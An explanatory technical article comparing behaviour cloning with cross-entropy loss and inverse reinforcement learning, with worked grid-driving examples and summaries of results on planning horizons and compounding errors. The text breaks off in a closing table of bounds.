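# Behaviour cloning with cross-entropy loss as a baseline and reference policy for inverse reinforcement learning

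## What do behaviour cloning and inverse reinforcement learning each take from demonstrations?

Behaviour cloning and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) are the two main ways of training a machine from recordings of someone doing a task. Behaviour cloning uses ordinary supervised learning to train a program to predict which action the demonstrator took in each recorded situation. The program then acts on its predictions. An IRL algorithm instead searches for a reward function, a numerical score for situations and actions, that rates the recorded behaviour highly. It usually then trains a policy to score well on that reward. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) divides imitation learning into these two approaches.

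Most of the literature calls the source of the recordings the "expert". "Demonstrator" is the safer word, since the person or system may not be especially good at the task.

Behaviour cloning is older than inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In 1988 Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University published ALVINN, a neural network that steered a vehicle from images of the road. According to Osa and colleagues, the network had 30 by 32 input units, one hidden layer of five units and 30 output units for choosing among discrete actions. Stuart Russell stated the IRL problem in 1998 as finding the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs and a model of its physical environment.

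### A driver on a grid of roads

Suppose a driver regularly crosses a town with a grid of streets to reach the same destination, and a recorder in the car logs every trip. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) use a similar drive across a city to contrast cloning with IRL.

The state $s$ describes the situation at the moment of a decision, which here is the intersection the car has reached. The action $a$ is the road the driver chooses from there: north, south, east or west. The transition dynamics $P(s' \mid s, a)$ give the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. On an empty grid they are nearly deterministic, but a driver who tries to turn east may miss the turn and end up one block north.

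A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. At one corner, this driver's policy might give a 70% probability of going east and 30% of going north. A trajectory $\tau$ is one recorded sequence of states and actions, here one trip, and its horizon is the number of decisions in it.

The reward $R(s, a)$ is a number assigned to taking action $a$ in state $s$. For a driver who cares only about time, the reward for each block would be minus the minutes spent on it. The return is the sum of rewards over a trajectory, so a trip of 12 blocks at 1.5 minutes each has a return of −18. Many formulations also multiply later rewards by a discount factor below 1. States, actions, dynamics and reward together make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the current state and action, not on how the car got there.

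The recorder logs states and actions but no rewards. A cloning algorithm never uses a reward, while an IRL algorithm has to infer one.

### Cloning, step by step

The recipe in Gammelli and colleagues' textbook has four steps: collect demonstrations, choose a form for the policy, choose a loss, minimise it. On the grid, the engineer cuts the logged trips into pairs, each an intersection and the road taken out of it. The policy $\pi_\theta$ might be a table of probabilities or a neural network, with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The usual loss for discrete actions is the cross-entropy, or log loss: the average negative log-probability that the policy gives to the demonstrated actions,

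$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i).$$

If the current policy gives three demonstrated turns probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, their losses, using natural logarithms, are 0.105, 0.693 and 2.303, and the average is 1.034. The third turn contributes nearly three quarters of the total. Raising the 0.9 to 1 would reduce the average only to 0.999, whereas doubling the 0.1 to 0.2 would reduce it to 0.803. A demonstrated action with probability zero makes the loss infinite. The demonstrator's choices that were unlikely under the policy therefore have the most influence on training, whether they were shrewd or mistaken.

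When the policy is a table with a free entry for every state and action, the cross-entropy loss can be minimised without a search. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) gives a solution that copies the demonstrator's observed action frequencies in every visited state and is uniform over actions in every unvisited state. If the log shows ten passes through a corner, seven east and three north, the cloned policy goes east with probability 0.7. At a corner missing from the log, it chooses each road with equal probability. A neural network will instead generalise from nearby corners, perhaps sensibly, but the loss contains no term for corners outside the data.

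Steering angles and motor torques are continuous, so the policy has to give a probability density in place of a probability. A common choice is a Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean $f_\theta(s)$ and variance $\sigma^2$, for which the loss on one action is

$$-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{(a - f_\theta(s))^2}{2\sigma^2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2).$$

If the variance is fixed, the second term is constant and the first is proportional to the squared error. With $\sigma$ at 5 degrees, a prediction that is 5 degrees off adds 0.5 to the loss, and one that is 10 degrees off adds 2. Osa and colleagues call squared error the most common choice of loss for cloning. Minimising it is maximum-likelihood estimation, as with cross-entropy, but under a Gaussian assumption that papers do not always state.

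### The same loss as a KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, or relative entropy, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, so the order matters.

Write $\pi_D$ for the demonstrator's policy. In any one state, the expected cross-entropy splits into two parts:

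$$-\sum_a \pi_D(a \mid s)\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = H(\pi_D(\cdot \mid s)) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_D(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

$H$ is the entropy of the demonstrator's choices, which measures how unpredictable they are. It does not depend on $\theta$, so it drops out of the optimisation (*Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset*, 2021). This leaves the KL divergence from demonstrator to learner, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. At the 70/30 corner, a clone that goes each way half the time has an expected cross-entropy of 0.693, of which 0.611 is the driver's entropy and 0.082 is divergence. No clone can remove the driver's entropy, so even a perfect clone of an unpredictable driver can have a cross-entropy well above zero.

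Minimising the divergence gives different results depending on its direction. A clone that always goes east at that corner has an infinite divergence from demonstrator to learner, because the driver sometimes goes north, but a divergence of only 0.357 from learner to demonstrator. Cloning minimises the divergence from demonstrator to learner, which spreads probability over everything the demonstrator did. Osa and colleagues point out that when the policy's form is too simple to represent several distinct habits, the fit averages over them. For example, if a driver passes a traffic island on the left in half the trips and on the right in the other half, a single Gaussian fitted to those steering angles has its mean pointing at the island.

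The argument extends from single turns to whole trips. The log-probability of a trajectory is a sum,

$$\log p_\theta(\tau) = \log \rho(s_0) + \sum_t \log P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) + \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of starting states. Only the last sum depends on $\theta$. If learner and demonstrator face the same dynamics, minimising the KL divergence between their distributions over trajectories gives the cloning objective again, a result that *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) derives with cross-entropy as the loss. This is why cloning can ignore the dynamics altogether. But the average runs over the demonstrator's trips and not the clone's, so the loss does not directly measure what happens after a wrong turn, and on a long trip such errors can compound.

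### The IRL loop

An IRL algorithm starts from the same logs and a guess at the reward. Many of the methods fit a template given in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018). The algorithm finds the policy that the guessed reward implies, compares that policy's behaviour with the demonstrations, and adjusts the reward to shrink the difference. It repeats these steps until the difference is small enough.

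The reward is often a weighted sum of features, $R(s,a) = w^\top \phi(s,a)$, where $\phi$ contains measurable properties that might matter and $w$ contains their weights. On the grid, the features could be blocks driven and traffic lights passed. A policy's feature expectations are the average totals of these features along its trajectories. Comparing feature expectations is a common way to do the third step.

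Say the logged trips average 14 blocks and 3 lights. The algorithm starts with a reward of −1 per block and nothing for lights. The best policy for that reward takes the shortest route, which has 10 blocks and 8 lights. This route has fewer blocks and more lights than the logged trips, so the algorithm lowers the reward for passing a light. At −0.5 per light, the short route still has the higher return, −14 against −15.5 for the driver's route. At −1 per light, the driver's route has the higher return, −17 against −18. If we compare only these two routes, any penalty above 0.8 per light explains the logs equally well. In general, many rewards fit the same behaviour.

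For each trial reward, inverse reinforcement learning has to find the policy that maximises return, which takes a lot of computation. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this search as a complete reinforcement-learning problem to solve in every iteration. Arora and Doshi identify it as the step that takes the most computation in each iteration, and note that the computation grows quickly because the number of states multiplies with every variable that describes them. A ten-by-ten grid has 100 states. If the destination can also be any cell, there are 10,000 states, and including the hour of the day raises the number to 240,000.

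### What goes in and what comes out

| | Behaviour cloning | Inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Data | States, each with the action taken in it | Trajectories, plus features or a neural network from which to build the reward |
| Environment during training | Not needed | Needed for trial runs, unless a dynamics model replaces them |
| Dynamics model | Not needed | Needed, unless the algorithm can sample trajectories |
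| Result | A policy | A reward, and usually a policy optimised for it |

Both standard forms have exceptions. Some cloning methods for robots learn a dynamics model to avoid trajectories that the robot cannot physically follow. In IRL, Osa and colleagues describe a trade-off between using a known dynamics model, which is data-efficient but hard to obtain for complicated machinery, and sampling, which works with unknown dynamics but needs many trial runs. In *Imitation Learning* (2022), Zheng, Verma and colleagues observed that cloning was common in real-world applications while most IRL work was still in simulation, and listed the inner reinforcement-learning loop as one of the obstacles.

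IRL can also have an advantage when demonstrations don't record actions. A video of the car from above shows where it went but not what the driver did with the wheel. It is unclear how to apply cloning to such a video, because cloning needs actions to predict, whereas some IRL methods can infer a goal from the images alone.

Where both methods are feasible, Osa and colleagues suggest learning whichever describes the behaviour more compactly, the policy or the reward. They cite a four-legged robot for which researchers learned a reward over terrain features, so that it could plan its footsteps on different ground. For tying knots with a surgical robot, relevant features are hard to specify, and researchers instead learned the distribution of movements directly from 9 to 20 demonstrations per task. The advice is sensible, but it assumes that one can tell in advance which description will be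 more compact.

### Two roles for a clone, and four ways to keep score

Researchers use cloned policies in IRL in two ways. They train a clone as a baseline on the same demonstrations to check whether the IRL method does better. A clone can also serve as the reference policy in relative entropy IRL, a method published in 2011 that measures deviation from that policy. The 2011 paper calls the reference policy the "baseline policy", as do Arora and Doshi, which invites confusion with an experimental baseline. The reference policy is part of the algorithm and need not be a clone.

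What it means for IRL to "do better" depends on the measure, and there are four in common use.

Return is the most direct measure. Researchers run both policies and add up the true reward for each, so they must know the true reward, as they do in a simulator or a game. Arora and Doshi recommend a closely related measure, the difference between the expected returns of the demonstrator's policy and the learned policy under the true reward.

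Action accuracy is the share of demonstrated actions that the learned policy reproduces. It can be computed without a reward, but it gives every state equal weight. A policy that matches the driver at 99 corners out of 100 could still miss the only bridge across the river, while one that differs at 30 corners could lose no time if both roads at each corner are equally quick.

Held-out log-likelihood is the average log-probability that a policy gives to the actions in trips kept back from training, which is the negative of the cross-entropy loss on those trips. It depends on the policy's confidence as well as its correctness, so it can rank policies differently from accuracy. Suppose each corner offers two roads. A policy that gives the right road a probability of 0.99 in nine cases out of ten and 0.0001 in the tenth has 90% accuracy and an average loss of 0.93. A more cautious policy that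 gives the right road 0.7 in eight cases and 0.3 in two has only 80% accuracy, but a lower loss of 0.53. Cloning has a built-in advantage on this measure because a clone is trained to maximise the same quantity on the training trips.

The last measure is performance after the environment changes. If the bridge closes, a clone may still give probability 0.7 to a road that no longer exists, whereas a planner with a reward for short trips with few lights can work out a new route. Arora and Doshi, following Russell, argue that rewards are inherently more transferable than policies, because even slight changes in the dynamics are likely to make a learned policy unusable. This is an argument from the structure of rewards and policies, not an experimental result. It also assumes that the reward was right and that the planner has a map of the new roads or can explore them.

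## If both methods maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations, where do they differ?

Behaviour cloning and the most common form of IRL both pick the policy that makes the logged trips most probable, but they choose from different sets of policies. Gammelli and colleagues call IRL an "orthogonal approach" to imitation because it looks for a reward while cloning looks for a policy, but the two methods are more similar than that suggests.

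### One likelihood, two sets of policies

Only the log action probabilities in a trajectory's log-probability depend on the learner's policy. Suppose a logged trip has three turns, to which a policy assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and each turn has a 95% chance of taking the car where the driver steered it. If the car went where it was steered all three times, the trip's probability under the policy is (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1) × 0.95³, or about 0.039. The factor of 0.95³ is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. Maximising the product of the action probabilities is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss, so behaviour cloning is maximum-likelihood estimation over the family of policies the engineer has chosen.

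Maximum causal entropy IRL maximises the same quantity. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as the most popular formulation of IRL. It models the demonstrator as maximising return plus an entropy bonus, which is an extra reward for varying one's actions. The policy that does this for a given reward is the soft-optimal policy, and it satisfies the soft Bellman equations:

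$$Q_\theta(s,a) = R_\theta(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_\theta(s'),$$

$$V_\theta(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q_\theta(s,a), \qquad \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \exp\big(Q_\theta(s,a) - V_\theta(s)\big).$$

$Q$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting soft-optimally afterwards, $V$ is the value of the state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The log-sum-exp is a softened version of the maximum over $Q$ that an ordinary planner would use for $V$. It gives 2.13 for two actions with values 2 and 0, and barely more than 10 for values 10 and 0. An action whose value is 1 higher than another's is 2.7 times as probable. No action has a probability of exactly zero, so the model can treat a demonstrator's lapses as random mistakes.

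To fit the logs, an IRL algorithm tries a setting of the reward parameters $\theta$, solves these equations for $\pi_\theta$, and adjusts $\theta$ to increase the sum of $\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ over the logged decisions. A cloning algorithm increases the same sum, but it might search over every policy a neural network can represent, whereas IRL searches over the soft-optimal policies for some class of rewards. Each of those soft-optimal policies depends on the dynamics, because $P$ appears in the equation for $Q$. The limits on the reward also matter, because the two methods would coincide if every state and action had a separate free reward.

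Gleave and Toyer also rewrite the likelihood in terms of the reward. Since $\log \pi_\theta$ equals $Q_\theta - V_\theta$, the values of successive states cancel along a trajectory, and the expected log-likelihood becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_D\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big] - V_\theta(s_0) + \text{constant}.$$

The first term is the average return of the demonstrator's trips. The second pools the returns of all the trips that could have begun at the same place. Fitting the reward therefore means raising the returns of the logged trips relative to those of the alternatives. This form is exact for the ordinary likelihood only when $\gamma$ is 1. For smaller values, Gleave and Toyer use a "discounted likelihood", in which later decisions count for less. The cancellation also requires the transitions in the data to follow the true dynamics. The transitions in a small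 log of unreliable turns may not, and the expression is then an approximation.

With deterministic dynamics and a fixed starting state, the model simplifies to maximum-entropy IRL, in which a trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its return. On the grid, with a reward of −1 per block and −1 per traffic light, the driver's usual route had a return of −17 and the shortest route −18. The usual route is therefore 2.7 times as probable as the shortest under the model.

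Gleave and Toyer warn that extending the same formula to uncertain outcomes, by multiplying in the transition probabilities, produces a risk-seeking model. For example, if a shortcut works one time in ten, the formula multiplies the successful trip's weight by 0.1, which is the same as subtracting 2.3 from its return. If that return is more than 2.3 above the safe route's, the formula makes the successful trip more probable than the safe route, however bad the other nine outcomes are. The soft Bellman equations avoid this by averaging over outcomes before comparing actions.

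### What each gradient compares

Yengera, Devidze and colleagues (2021), in *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations*, analyse a learner of each kind. Their CrossEnt-BC learner is a cloner that gives each action a score, $H_\theta(s,a) = \theta^\top\phi(s,a)$, and chooses actions with probability proportional to $\exp H_\theta$. Their MaxEnt-IRL learner uses the same linear form for its reward and follows the soft-optimal policy. For one demonstration, the gradients of the log-likelihood are

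$$\text{cloning:}\quad \sum_t \Big(\phi(s_t,a_t) - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)}\big[\phi(s_t,a)\big]\Big),$$

$$\text{IRL:}\quad \sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau' \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s'_t,a'_t)\Big].$$

Both gradients are observed features minus expected features. In cloning, the expectation is over a single action in a logged state. In IRL, it is over whole trajectories $\tau'$ that the learner's own policy would produce, including ones through corners the driver never visited. An IRL algorithm therefore has to run a planner at every gradient step, while cloning needs only the logged corners.

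The two methods therefore match different things. A fitted cloner matches the average features of the driver's choices in the states the driver visited. A fitted IRL policy, when it drives by itself, has the same feature expectations as the driver. If the true reward is a weighted sum of those features, the IRL policy also earns the same return as the driver, whatever the true weights are. Cloning guarantees neither result when the clone drives by itself.

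Feature matching was the original motivation for maximum causal entropy IRL. Many policies match the demonstrator's feature expectations, and the method selects the one with the highest causal entropy, meaning its actions are the least predictable from the state. The reward weights are the Lagrange multipliers that enforce this match. This justification does not hold when the reward is a neural network rather than a linear function of the features, though Gleave and Toyer say that the method still seems to work well in practice.

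The two learners have exactly the same set of policies when $\gamma = 0$. The soft Bellman equations then give $Q_\theta = R_\theta$, so the soft-optimal policy chooses actions with probability proportional to $\exp(\theta^\top\phi(s,a))$, just as the CrossEnt-BC learner does. A linear cloner is therefore equivalent to a soft-optimal planner that counts only the immediate reward.

### Two forks and a patch of grass

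A small example shows what the extra planning contributes. A driver makes ten trips from each of two forks. At fork 1, one branch crosses a tile of grass and then reaches a goal, and the driver takes it on eight of the ten trips. At fork 2, one branch crosses a tile of grass but reaches no goal, and the driver takes it on two of the ten trips. The other branch at each fork has no features, and rewards are not discounted.

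A cloner whose only feature is whether the next tile is grass has one weight, shared between the forks, so it must give the grassy branch the same probability at both. The driver went onto the grass in 10 of the 20 trips, so the best weight is 0, which gives each branch a probability of 50%. The average cross-entropy is then 0.693, no better than tossing a coin.

The IRL learner has one reward weight for grass and one for the goal. With both at 0, its policy takes each branch half the time, so over 20 trips it would cross 10 tiles of grass and reach 5 goals. The logs contain 10 tiles of grass and 8 goals. The gradient is therefore 0 for grass and +3 for the goal, and a step of 0.2 times the gradient raises the goal's weight to 0.6. The policy now takes the grassy branch at fork 1 about 65% of the time and would cross 11.5 tiles of grass, compared with the driver's 10. The gradient for grass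 becomes −1.5, and its weight starts to fall.

Training ends with a reward of −1.39 for grass and +2.77 for the goal. The grassy branch at fork 1 is worth 1.39 in total, and the soft value of the fork is $\log(e^{1.39} + 1)$, or 1.61. The probability of taking the branch is $e^{1.39 - 1.61}$, which is 80%. At fork 2 the grass doesn't lead to the goal, and the same calculation gives 20%. The average cross-entropy falls to 0.500, which is the entropy of the driver's own choices, so no policy could achieve a lower cross-entropy on these data.

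A second cloner has a separate weight for each fork. It also predicts 80% and 20%, with the same loss of 0.500. Comparing held-out likelihood on more trips from these two forks would not distinguish it from the IRL learner. Their predictions differ at a third fork, which is not in the logs, where one branch has a plain tile and then a goal.

| Branch | Driver | Cloner, next tile only | Cloner, one weight per fork | IRL |
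|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork 1: grass, then goal | 80% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Fork 2: grass, then nothing | 20% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| New fork: plain tile, then goal | Not logged | 50% | No basis for a prediction | 94% |

The IRL learner can make a prediction here because it has estimated the goal's value separately from the penalty for the grass in front of it. The second cloner has learned only what happens at two places.

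This limit comes from the first cloner's inputs, not from cloning itself. If an engineer gave it the total grass and goals along each branch, it would find the same two weights and also predict 94%. But computing those totals means tracing the branches, which requires the dynamics. That is easy with one decision per trip. With more forks further on, the totals depend on what the driver will choose there, which the soft Bellman equations compute.

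The 94% could also be wrong. Osa and colleagues write that an IRL policy is valid as long as the estimated reward represents the desired behaviour, and a cloned policy is valid as long as its mapping from states to actions is. Suppose the driver doesn't mind grass and avoids the branch at fork 2 because it is a dead end. The correct weight for grass is then 0, the goal is worth only 1.39, and the driver would take the new branch 80% of the time. We can't tell which explanation is right from the logs of the two forks. The learner got 94% because its features included grass but not dead ends.

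### Both learners on simulated roads

Yengera and colleagues trained both kinds of learner in a simple driving simulator. It has 40 separate roads, each two lanes wide and ten cells long, in eight types that range from nearly empty to crowded with cars or pedestrians. The car moves forward at every step and can steer left, go straight or steer right. Steering left from the left lane or right from the right lane puts it in a random lane. The reward is −1 for hitting a stone, −5 for a car and −10 for a pedestrian. On one type of road, driving in a lane for high-occupancy vehicles gives a reward of 1 per cell, but −5 where police are present. No linear reward can represent that combination, so both learners used scores with an added squared term.

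The experiments tested how a teacher should order demonstrations. The proposed teacher picks the trajectory with the highest ratio of its probability under the teacher's policy to its probability under the learner's current policy. This favours trajectories that are likely for the teacher but unlikely for the learner. The rule uses only likelihoods, so it applies unchanged to behaviour cloning and IRL learners.

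Yengera and colleagues averaged results over ten runs, with some learners that already knew one of the eight road types and others that knew four. For both kinds of learner, reward rose faster with this teacher than with demonstrations in random order. For the IRL learner, it also outperformed a teacher that knew the learner's parameters and update rule exactly. They prove that the linear MaxEnt-IRL learner converges fast under deterministic dynamics. For the cloner, they show only that the same kinds of demonstration help, and that proof relies on an approximation.

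None of this establishes which learner is better, because the published curves compare teachers. The simulator would also be a poor test of the learners, because planning ahead gains almost nothing on its roads. From either lane, one action leads to the left lane, one to the right lane and one to a random lane. The car's current lane therefore doesn't limit where it can go later, and the best action depends only on the next cell. The cloner's features are the expected contents of that cell. With linear scores, the cloner can represent exactly the policies that are soft-optimal for some linear reward, with weights that differ only by the discount factor. With squared terms, the two learners differ only in how they score the action that leads to a random lane.

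The same point helps to explain a later result in *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* (Zayanov, Melo and Lopes, 2023), where a teacher had the harder task of training a learner whose policy it could not see. In each round, the learner drove one trip, and the teacher inferred a reward from that trip by maximum causal entropy IRL and then chose a demonstration. The learner was actually a linear CrossEnt-BC cloner, which has no reward function.

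Averaged over 16 runs, the teacher still brought the learner's expected return within 0.5 of the optimum in 46 rounds. A teacher that knew the learner's policy exactly took 27 rounds, and one that chose demonstrations at random took 96. A version using the standard IRL and query-selection algorithms took 102. Those algorithms assume that all the observed trips come from one fixed policy, but this learner's policy changed after every demonstration.

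On these roads, any linear CrossEnt-BC cloner is soft-optimal for some linear reward, so the teacher's model of its pupil was correct. I therefore would not take the result as evidence that a reward describes cloners well in general.

### Planning horizons between the two

With a discount factor of 0, the linear IRL learner becomes a behaviour cloner. With one near 1, it plans across the whole trip, and values in between give a range of methods. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025) presents this difference in planning horizon as the main distinction between the two approaches. Cloning matches the demonstrator one action at a time, while IRL matches trajectories over many steps or, in adversarial versions, the states that those trajectories visit.

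At an intermediate value, $\gamma = 0.5$, the learner still fits both logged forks exactly, but the goal's weight has to double to 5.55 because the goal is one step beyond the grass. For a new goal at the same distance, the prediction is still 94%. For a goal one tile further away, it drops to 80%, while the prediction without discounting stays at 94%. At $\gamma = 0$, the goal has no influence from either distance.

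It would seem natural to give the IRL algorithm the demonstrator's own discount factor, $\gamma_0$. Xu and colleagues argue that a smaller one, $\hat\gamma$, often gives a better policy when data are limited. They assume a deterministic, optimal demonstrator and $N$ recorded state-action pairs. With probability at least $1-\delta$, their proof bounds the value lost by the learned policy, in the worst starting state, by

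$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\hat\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{|S|\,|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|}{\delta}} \;+\; \frac{\gamma_0-\hat\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\hat\gamma)}\,R_{\max}.$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $|S|$ is the number of states and $|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|$ is the number of policies that can be optimal at discount factor $\hat\gamma$. The first term is the error from estimating a reward with too little data. It grows with $\hat\gamma$ because more policies can be optimal when distant rewards have more weight, and fewer of them can be ruled out with a small log. The second term is the error from planning less far ahead than the demonstrator, and it shrinks to zero as $\hat\gamma$ approaches $\gamma_0$. The value of $\hat\gamma$ that best balances the two terms can therefore be below $\gamma_0$.

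The bound supports the direction of the effect better than its size. With 100 states, 100 recorded pairs, a maximum reward of 1, a $\gamma_0$ of 0.99 and 95% confidence, the bound is at least about 99.4 for every $\hat\gamma$, even if the number of policies stays at one. No policy can lose more than 100 in value, so the bound excludes almost nothing.

Xu and colleagues state that, under mild conditions, the number of policies a planner can produce rises from one at $\hat\gamma = 0$ to at least $|S|(|A|-1)^{|S|-1}$ near 1, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. With 100 states and four actions, that lower bound is about $10^{49}$. But the count of one holds only if the action with the highest immediate reward in each state is fixed in advance, as their proof assumes. Short planning restricts the policies only when something else already limits the reward. If the reward can vary freely, a planner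 with $\hat\gamma = 0$ can produce any deterministic policy, because the reward can favour the desired action in each state.

The experiments are more persuasive. Xu and colleagues used two grid worlds with a few rewarding goals and two "object worlds" in which rewards depend on nearby objects, all with a true discount factor of 0.99. They ran maximum-entropy IRL and an older linear-programming method, and counted the states in which the learned policy chose a different action from the demonstrator. For both methods, in all four tasks and with every amount of data, the best planning horizon was shorter than the true one. With limited data, errors generally fell as the horizon grew, then rose sharply.

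However, the best horizon was long when demonstrations were scarcest, fell steeply with a moderate amount of data, and then gradually rose again as data accumulated. Xu and colleagues' explanation is that with very few demonstrations, extending behaviour to nearby unvisited states matters more than protecting against overfitting. A short horizon is therefore not always best when data are scarce.

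With plentiful data, the linear-programming method made few errors even at very small discount factors, where it was matching the demonstrator step by step. Xu and colleagues connect this to Spencer and colleagues' earlier observation that simple cloning can outperform IRL when there are enough demonstrations. Maximum-entropy IRL did worse at short horizons because its reward was linear in the state features and could not reproduce individual actions precisely. These experiments did not include a separately trained clone, so the link to cloning is indirect. Like action accuracy, the error count does not measure lost return.

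In practice, researchers can use the demonstrations to choose the horizon. Xu and colleagues held back 20% of the recorded pairs, tried 20 discount factors below 0.99 and kept the one with the fewest errors on the held-back pairs. The resulting policies were nearly as good as those from a discount factor chosen using the demonstrator's action in every state, and consistently better than those from the true value of 0.99.

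## Does cloning have to get worse as tasks get longer?

The classical argument for IRL over cloning is that a clone's mistakes lead to more mistakes. A clone has good data only for the places the demonstrator drove. After one wrong turn, the car may reach a corner that is missing from the log, where its next choice is more likely to be wrong too. An IRL algorithm with a map or a simulator tries out its own policy during training, so it can correct any drift.

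Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that these compounding errors can make a clone's total task loss grow with the square of the horizon. Suppose the clone disagrees with the demonstrator in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the decisions on the demonstrator's own trips, and each decision has a task loss between 0 and 1. Over $H$ decisions, the clone's total task loss is then at most $H^2\epsilon$ higher than the demonstrator's. With a 1% error rate and 100 decisions, we would expect one wrong decision if errors did not spread, but the bound on the extra task loss is 100, the maximum possible.

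Three states are enough to reach the bound. Suppose every trip has 100 decisions and begins at a junction where one turn leads to a motorway and the other to a muddy track, and the car never leaves the road it enters. The demonstrator always takes the motorway. A clone that always gets the junction wrong but would drive perfectly on the motorway makes one wrong decision out of 100 on the demonstrator's trips, so its measured error rate is 1%. When it drives by itself, it enters the track, where it has no data. If it always chooses wrongly there too, all 100 of its decisions are wrong.

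The damage is smaller when a second mistake can undo the first. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. If the program should copy a 0 or 1 but flips it 1% of the time, its output is wrong after an odd number of flips and right again after an even number. Kääriäinen's formula gives 0.52 expected wrong outputs over 10 steps and 28.7 over 100, about 55 times as many.

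Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to train over several rounds of interaction with the demonstrator. In DAgger, the algorithm that Ross and colleagues proposed, the clone drives, the demonstrator says what it would have done in each state the clone reached, and the clone is retrained with those answers added to the data. If the clone's error rate on its own trips is $\epsilon$, its extra cost is at most $uH\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. On a grid where a wrong turn adds two blocks, $u$ is 2, so a 1% error rate over 100 decisions adds at most 2 blocks. On the muddy track $u$ is about 100, so the guarantee is no better than before.

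### Log loss and whole trips

Training on even one trip would rule out the clone in the junction example, because every logged trip passes the junction and shows that the clone is wrong there. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed whole trips to show that cloning with log loss can avoid the quadratic penalty.

The older analysis bounds the loss in two steps. First, with $n$ logged trips and a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies, the clone's error rate per decision is at most about $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, with probability $1-\delta$. Second, Ross and Bagnell's argument multiplies that rate by $H$ and by the largest possible return, $R$. Foster and colleagues note that each step is tight by itself, but the same case need not be the worst for both, so the product can overstate the loss.

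Their analysis starts from the fact that minimising log loss is maximum-likelihood estimation over whole trajectories. Standard theory then bounds the squared Hellinger distance between the clone's trips and the demonstrator's:

$$D_H^2(P,Q) = \sum_\tau \Big(\sqrt{P(\tau)} - \sqrt{Q(\tau)}\Big)^2 \;\le\; \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

This distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 2 when they have no trip in common. The bound contains no $H$.

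Foster and colleagues bound the lost return using $\rho$, the probability that, on a trip driven by one policy, the other would choose a different action at least once. If the demonstrator is deterministic, $\rho$ is at most four times the squared Hellinger distance. Trips without a disagreement lose no return, and any other trip loses at most $R$, so the clone's expected loss is at most $R\rho$.

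The value of $\rho$ is the same whichever policy drives, because the two are on the same trip until they first disagree. The analysis can therefore move from the demonstrator's trips to the clone's without the extra factor of $H$. The result is

$$J(\pi_D) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $J$ is expected return and $\hat\pi$ is the clone. With 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 trips and 95% confidence, the clone loses at most 8.5% of $R$, whether a trip has 10 decisions or 10,000. Leaving out constants, the older bound already allows a loss of 99% of $R$ at 100 decisions.

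Long trips are still harder for a clone with a fixed error rate per decision. If it has an independent 1% chance of error at each decision, it makes at least one error on 63% of 100-decision trips. The theorem instead assumes a fixed number of logged trips. Longer trips contain more decisions to learn from, and under the theorem's assumptions this offsets the extra chances of error.

The demonstrator's policy must be in $\Pi$ (realizability), but it need not be optimal. The complexity of $\Pi$, measured here by $\log|\Pi|$, must also not grow much with $H$, which depends on whether the policy uses the same parameters at every step. On a grid of 100 corners with four roads each, using one table of choices for every decision gives $\log|\Pi| = 100\log 4$, or about 139. Using a separate table for each of 50 decisions gives about 6,931, and the same guarantee then requires 50 times as many trips.

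Foster and colleagues' bounds for deterministic demonstrators, without constants, are as follows. $\Pi_h$ is the set of candidate policies for step $h$.

| Reward | Parameters shared across steps | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse: return at most $R$, whatever the horizon | $R\log\lvert\Pi\rvert / n$ | $HR\log(\max_h\lvert\Pi_h\rvert) / n$ |
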